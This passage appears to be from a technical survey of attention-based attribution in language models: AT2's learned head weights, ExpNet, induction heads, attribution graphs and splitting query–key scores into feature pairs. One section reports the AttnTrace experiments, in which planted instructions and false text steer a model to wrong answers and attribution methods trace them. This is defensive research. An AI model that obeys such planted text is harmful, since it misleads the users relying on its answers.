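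AT2 therefore keeps the heads separate. For a source $s$ and a statement $Y$ with $|Y|$ tokens, it calculates one number for each head $h$ in each layer $\ell$, and then a weighted sum:

$$a_{\ell h}(s) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{j \in Y}\sum_{i \in s}\alpha^{\ell h}_{ji}, \qquad \tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

Here $\alpha^{\ell h}_{ji}$ is the attention weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ places on token $i$ of the source when the model produces token $j$ of the statement. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ sets how much that head contributes to the source's score, $\tau(s)$. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so AT2 learns 1,024 coefficients for it.

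The following example has two heads and three passages. The learned coefficients are 5 for head A and 0.2 for head B.

| Passage | Attention, head A | Attention, head B | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.37 |

The plain average ranks passage 3 first because head B attends to it strongly. AT2 ranks it last because attention from head B has been a poor predictor of the effects of removing a passage.

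To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 random removals in each of 2,000 training examples, blocking the model's attention to the removed tokens. AT2's prediction for each removal is the sum of the remaining sources' scores. They started with equal coefficients, which give the plain average, and adjusted them so that the predictions correlated as closely as possible with the measured probabilities, which they converted as in ContextCite.

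Because a correlation does not depend on scale, the scores rank the sources of one statement, but a score of 2 does not correspond to any particular fall in probability.

### Accuracy and cost

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using a set of news summaries and three sets of questions about documents. They also tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and included sentences of that reasoning among the sources. Each dataset supplied 400 test examples.

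AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and gradients on two measures. The first is the fall in the statement's log-probability when the five highest-scoring sources are removed. The second is the rank correlation between predicted and measured probabilities over many random removals. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's procedure with a substantial number of runs, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention again did poorly.

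The comparison with gradients is weaker than it appears because the baseline used only gradient magnitudes, which measure sensitivity rather than contribution. The experiments did not include gradient times input or AttnLRP, which might have done better. Both evaluation measures are also based on removing sources, and AT2 is trained to predict the effects of such removals.

A separate experiment provides some evidence that avoids this circularity. For questions that need two passages among many distractors, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring passages and had the model answer again. The answers improved more than they did when passages were selected using averaged attention or 32 runs of ContextCite's procedure.

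AT2's clearest advantage is its speed. Scoring an answer took less than half the time of one forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass, including the time to recalculate the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention do not store. Reaching comparable accuracy without AT2 took at least 32 forward passes. Training AT2 took about 64,000 passes, as many as ContextCite would use to explain 2,000 answers at 32 passes each. AT2 therefore saves computation overall only for someone who explains more than about 2,000 answers from the same model.

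### Training on human highlighting instead

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, also trained a system, ExpNet, to turn attention weights into scores, but with a different target. ExpNet explains the predictions of BERT classifiers. For each token, it takes the attention weights to and from the class token in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, 24 weights in total. A small network with 16 hidden units turns these into a probability that the token is important.

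ExpNet learned from words marked as justifying the correct label. People marked these words in a set of hateful and offensive posts. For film reviews and ungrammatical sentences, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training examples, and people marked the test examples. Mihaila trained ExpNet on two of the three tasks at a time and tested it on the third. The table shows F1 scores for agreement with human markings.

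| Method | Film reviews | Ungrammatical sentences | Hateful posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Best of 12 other explanation methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| Averaged attention, last layer | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random words | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

ExpNet had the highest F1 score on every task, although it was not trained on any examples from the task it was tested on. The result for ungrammatical sentences is doubtful, because random marking beat all 12 existing methods. Those methods were set to mark 15 tokens per sentence, which may be nearly every token in a short sentence. The lower end of ExpNet's margin of error on that task (±0.079) is also close to the random score. On a measure that needs no cut-off between important and unimportant words, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on two of the three tasks.

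These scores measure plausibility, or how closely ExpNet's explanations match human annotations. If a classifier relied on an irrelevant word to identify hateful posts, people would not mark that word, and ExpNet would learn not to highlight it. Training and testing only on correct predictions makes this problem harder to notice. Mihaila prefers human agreement as a standard because removal tests have their own faults, and accepts that the outputs reflect how annotators reason. Finding out what the classifier relied on requires a different target.

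### What calibration supplies

AT2 and ExpNet both compute a learned function of attention weights, but their scores mean different things because researchers trained them to predict different things. Attention weights carry information about influence, but they measure it only after someone calibrates them against removal experiments, just as the height of the liquid in a thermometer measures temperature only after someone has marked a scale against known values.

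In the one-layer classifier, a word's contribution was its attention weight times its projected value, which could differ for every word. AT2 has no access to the values, so it replaces them, and everything the network computes afterwards, with one constant scale per head. This can work if a head does roughly the same job in every text, such as copying numbers into the answer, because attention from it then usually has a similar effect. It cannot work for a head that makes the statement more likely when it attends to one passage and less likely when it attends to another, because both effects share the same scale.

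AT2 produces a saliency map, as defined here, from attention weights. Its scores estimate an effect on a chosen statement and can be negative if a coefficient is negative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two limits that training doesn't remove. First, adding up scores ignores interactions, such as two passages that matter only together. Second, attention helps predict every candidate for the next word, so a model that gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4 probably attends to evidence for both.

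### When the coefficients stop holding

AT2's coefficients apply only to the model they were learned for. Head 4 of layer 19 in Phi-3.5-mini, for example, has no counterpart at the same position in Llama. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Phi's largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while Llama's were spread more evenly. Each model therefore needs its own training runs. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which companies do not provide for closed models.

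It is less clear how well the coefficients transfer to new tasks. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients learned from the task itself. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) got less consistent results in *AttnTrace*, where they ran AT2 with its default settings on Llama-3.1-8B. They planted texts in the documents to steer the model towards a wrong answer, then counted how many of each method's five top-ranked passages were planted. The planted texts were instructions in the first three datasets and mostly false information in the last three.

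| Dataset | Averaged attention | AT2 | ContextCite | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| QMSum | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Natural Questions | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| MS MARCO | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.34 |

AT2 beat averaged attention on all three datasets with planted instructions and lost to it on all three with false information. Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful heads depend on the task, and that attention spreads out when several passages lead the model to the same answer. The first explanation fits the reversal better, since spreading should hurt averaged attention as well. Leave-one-out did badly throughout, as one would expect, because each question had five planted texts and removing one left the other four.

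Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, trained AT2's coefficients separately for each model and task and used the resulting scores to find supporting evidence. Learned coefficients worked better than equal ones in almost every case, including on two new datasets. All the attention-based methods worked better for Llama models than for Qwen models. They also worked less well when a passage supported the answer without containing it word for word, as happens with the first steps of a chain of facts.

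The text that a model writes while reasoning also made its answers harder to trace. The methods improved when Buchmann and Gurevych hid this text before calculating the attention weights. One likely reason is that the model had already copied the relevant facts into its reasoning and could take them from there instead of from the documents. An experiment that removes passages but keeps the reasoning would have the same problem, because the answer would stay probable without the original passage.

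Even perfect coefficients would share the limits of what they estimate. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that a passage can support an answer and still score near zero if the model learned the same fact in training. They compared the rankings of passages before and after further training that taught the model some of the information. For ContextCite on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.42, where 1 means identical.

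Trinh and colleagues call these low scores unfaithful, but the scores may be correct under the removal definition, since a model that has already learned a fact relies less on the passage that states it. A low score misleads only readers who take it to mean that the passage is irrelevant. Readers checking whether the answer is true still need the supporting passage, which neither ContextCite nor AT2 is designed to find.

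## Explaining the attention weights themselves in language models

AT2 learns how much each head's attention should count, but it does not explain why a head attended to one passage rather than another. Some researchers treat the attention weight as an intermediate result that itself needs explaining. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) write in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that the tools for explaining it are still missing.

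### Induction heads

The standard example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, illustrate it with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The obvious next word is "Sally". In the simplest account, two heads in different layers produce it:

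1. At "Sally", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token and copies information from it. The hidden state at "Sally" now records that the word before was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head computes a query that matches the keys of positions preceded by "Aunt". It therefore attends to "Sally".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Sally" to the last position, which makes "Sally" more probable as the next word.

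The second and third steps use different matrices. If $\mathbf{x}_q$ is the hidden state at the receiving position and $\mathbf{x}_k$ the one at the position it attends to, the raw attention score and the resulting contribution are

$$z = \frac{\mathbf{x}_q^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,\mathbf{x}_k}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{contribution} = \alpha\, W_O W_V\,\mathbf{x}_k$$

Researchers call the first calculation the query–key (QK) circuit and the second the output–value (OV) circuit.

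An attention map of the induction head shows the second "Aunt" attending to "Sally", which is correctly the position the head reads from. It does not show that this position matched because of the first "Aunt", which may be completely dark in the map. A map of the earlier head would show "Sally" attending to "Aunt", but neither map shows that the induction head depends on what the earlier head copied. The induction head's map also doesn't show what the head copied from "Sally", or whether the copy made "Sally" more or less likely as the next word.

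Even this account is too simple for real induction heads. Causal scrubbing is a test that scrambles whatever an account treats as irrelevant and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that, in a small model, a simple account like the one above explained 35 percent of the loss (the prediction error that training minimizes), and a somewhat more general one explained 89 percent. The heads also used information that reached them by other routes.

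### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. In March 2025 they published a way of tracing an output back through a model's internal steps, which they draw as an attribution graph. It works as follows:

1. Train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given text, and many correspond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas.
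2. Run the model on one prompt and record the active features. Add "error nodes" for the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one.
3. Hold the attention weights and the normalization factors fixed at their values for this prompt, so that the direct effect of one feature on another is linear.
4. Connect each source $s$ to each later feature or output $t$ with an edge of strength

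$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the derivative of the target's input with respect to that activity. An edge is gradient times input between two features inside the network. Because the steps in between are linear, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input. When an edge passes through an attention head, the attention weight is one of the factors in $w_{s\to t}$.

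*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Claude model from 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model continues with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while "capital" features activate features for saying the name of a capital. Both groups then promote "Austin". The graph contains a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

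The graph describes a model with substituted parts, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. A heatmap over the prompt could not show that step, because the prompt does not contain the word "Texas".

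For "Aunt Sally", the same method produces a graph in which features at "Sally" lead directly to the output "Sally". This is accurate, but it leaves out the interesting part, why the model attended to "Sally", because the method takes the attention weights as given. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many cases of this kind.

Treating attention weights as fixed can also hide a word's influence. Ameisen and colleagues gave an 18-layer research model the start of an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", and "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affected where the model attended. Ali and colleagues' version of gradient times input can miss this kind of influence too.

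### Splitting the attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied part of what was missing. They first trained sparse autoencoders, which describe each hidden state as a sum of a few active features, a constant bias and an error:

$$\mathbf{x}_q = \sum_i a_i\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}_q, \qquad \mathbf{x}_k = \sum_j a'_j\mathbf{f}_j + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}_k$$

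The vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i$ and $a'_j$ are the activities at the two positions. The raw attention score multiplies the two hidden states, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features:

$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\Big(\sum_i\sum_j a_i\,a'_j\;\mathbf{f}_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,\mathbf{f}_j \;+\; \text{terms containing } \mathbf{b},\ \mathbf{e}_q \text{ or } \mathbf{e}_k\Big)$$

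The terms add up to the score, and a positive term means that the pair attracts attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the bias terms for a similar sum. Some of these bias terms combine the query with the key's bias, which is the same at every position. Normalization aside, such a term changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so even a large one has no effect on the attention weights.

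Attribution, the idea behind saliency methods, can also be applied to an attention weight. The output to be explained is then a raw attention score instead of a class score, and the inputs are features inside the network instead of words or pixels.

Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge in the graph, to find which heads' scores to examine. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried "Sally" to the last position seemed to combine two rules, one to attend to any name and one to attend to the name of an aunt or uncle. To test the second rule, they selected 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads and suppressed the features for the name of an aunt or uncle at "Sally", but only where these heads used them to compute attention scores. The model stopped answering "Sally" and gave generic names for aunts instead.

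The researchers suspect they had to change so many heads because other heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the attention of the heads they were not changing, fewer than half as many changes were enough.

### A test with a yellow banana

Another of their examples shows more clearly what the pairs add. When asked to answer yes or no, Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Yes" for "The color of a banana is yellow?" and "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". In both cases, heads at the colour word attend to "banana", and the features there are fairly similar, so the features alone did not explain the opposite answers.

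Kamath and colleagues found that different heads carried the information in the two cases. They call one group concordance heads and the other discordance heads. The pairs of features had opposite effects on their attention scores:

| Pair of features | Concordance heads | Discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| "Yellow" in the query, "banana" in the key | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
| "Red" in the query, "banana" in the key | Lowers the score | Raises the score |

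They then took the prompt with "yellow" and changed only the queries of these heads, suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads appeared to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out the correct colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence of that.

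The example also shows why the method scores pairs. These heads attend to "yellow" only in combination with a matching noun. Gradient times input would credit the whole yellow–banana term to "yellow" and again to "banana", counting it twice.

Changing one feature in the queries of selected heads is also a much narrower intervention than deleting a word. Grimsley and colleagues argued that nobody can manipulate attention surgically. This intervention comes closer to doing so than the 2019 experiments did, although the features are only approximations.

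### Why this does not replace a heatmap

A saliency map of the banana prompt would show which words affected the "Yes". It would probably highlight "banana" and "yellow", which might be enough for someone checking whether the model had used the right words. It would not show that some heads compare the two words, or help someone predict what those heads do when the prompt contains a sum.

Splitting an attention score into its components does not measure how much any word mattered to the answer. A head can attend to a word for a clear reason and then copy almost nothing from it, as happens with attention sinks. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that even within a head that affects the output, the features that matter for the output are not necessarily those that determine the attention score. To explain an answer, researchers therefore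 need to understand both the circuit that sets the attention scores and the circuit that determines what the head copies, as well as what later layers do with the result.

### Other ways of dividing the score

Lee and colleagues divide the score without training any features. They choose a property in advance, such as belonging to the category "fruit", and collect queries for it. They average the products of these queries with the keys of matching tokens, do the same for non-matching tokens, and subtract one average from the other. The difference gives the directions in which queries and keys represent the property.

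They tried this on heads of Llama 3.1-8B that pick out the items of a requested category from a list. For each of five categories, a single direction was enough. Swapping the components along this direction between the keys of, say, a fruit and an animal shifted attention from one to the other, far more than swapping random components did. But some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use properties the method missed.

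In prompts that assign objects to boxes ("the jam is in box Z"), Lee and colleagues split each attention score into a part due to the order of the objects, a part due to their identity, and a remainder that shows how much is still unexplained. The main drawback of this approach is that researchers find only the properties they think to look for.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that Kamath and colleagues' approach did not find units that span several heads. Their own method divides the weight matrices themselves into simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of query pieces and key pieces, and one piece can act in many heads at once.

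In the second layer of a small language model, one head gave about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. People would normally call it the previous-token head. But other heads in the layer also attended to recent tokens, and removing a single query piece sharply reduced this attention in all the heads where it had been strong. Removing other query pieces made hardly any difference. Explaining only that one head would have described only part of the mechanism.

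The model has 67 million parameters and four layers, so the result may not carry over to large models. The division into pieces is also fragile. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal would change the output most. The change, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that fewer attention connections remain to be explained. In one example, a few heads turn a representation of "large" into one of "small". The resulting explanation is easier to read, but it describes the modified model rather than the original.

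### Errors and labour

Anthropic's method starts with training a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI, for a model with 9 billion parameters. Even when they replaced the feed-forward blocks of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

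Error nodes fill this gap in the arithmetic, but nobody can interpret them, so tracing has to stop when it reaches one. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features. They could not fully trace how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the information arriving from other words.

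Splitting a raw score also does not fully explain an attention weight, because the weight depends on the scores at all the other positions. A score of 2 gives a weight of 0.67 if the other two scores are 1 and 0, but only 0.12 if they are 4 and 0, even though the list of pairs behind the score of 2 could be identical in both cases. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the lists for the competing positions, but must look through them by hand. They also left out the effect of word order, which would matter if the prompt mentioned two aunts.

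The amount researchers have to read is a serious obstacle. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, one head's score between those positions involves 10,000 feature pairs. A graph of a short prompt can have millions of edges, and even after pruning it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs, which did not yet explain attention, gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

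The labels can also be wrong. In a study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues checked their labels against every pair of two-digit numbers. They found that a feature they had labeled as detecting any sum ending in 5 was actually for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Nobody can check a label like "name of an aunt or uncle" this completely.
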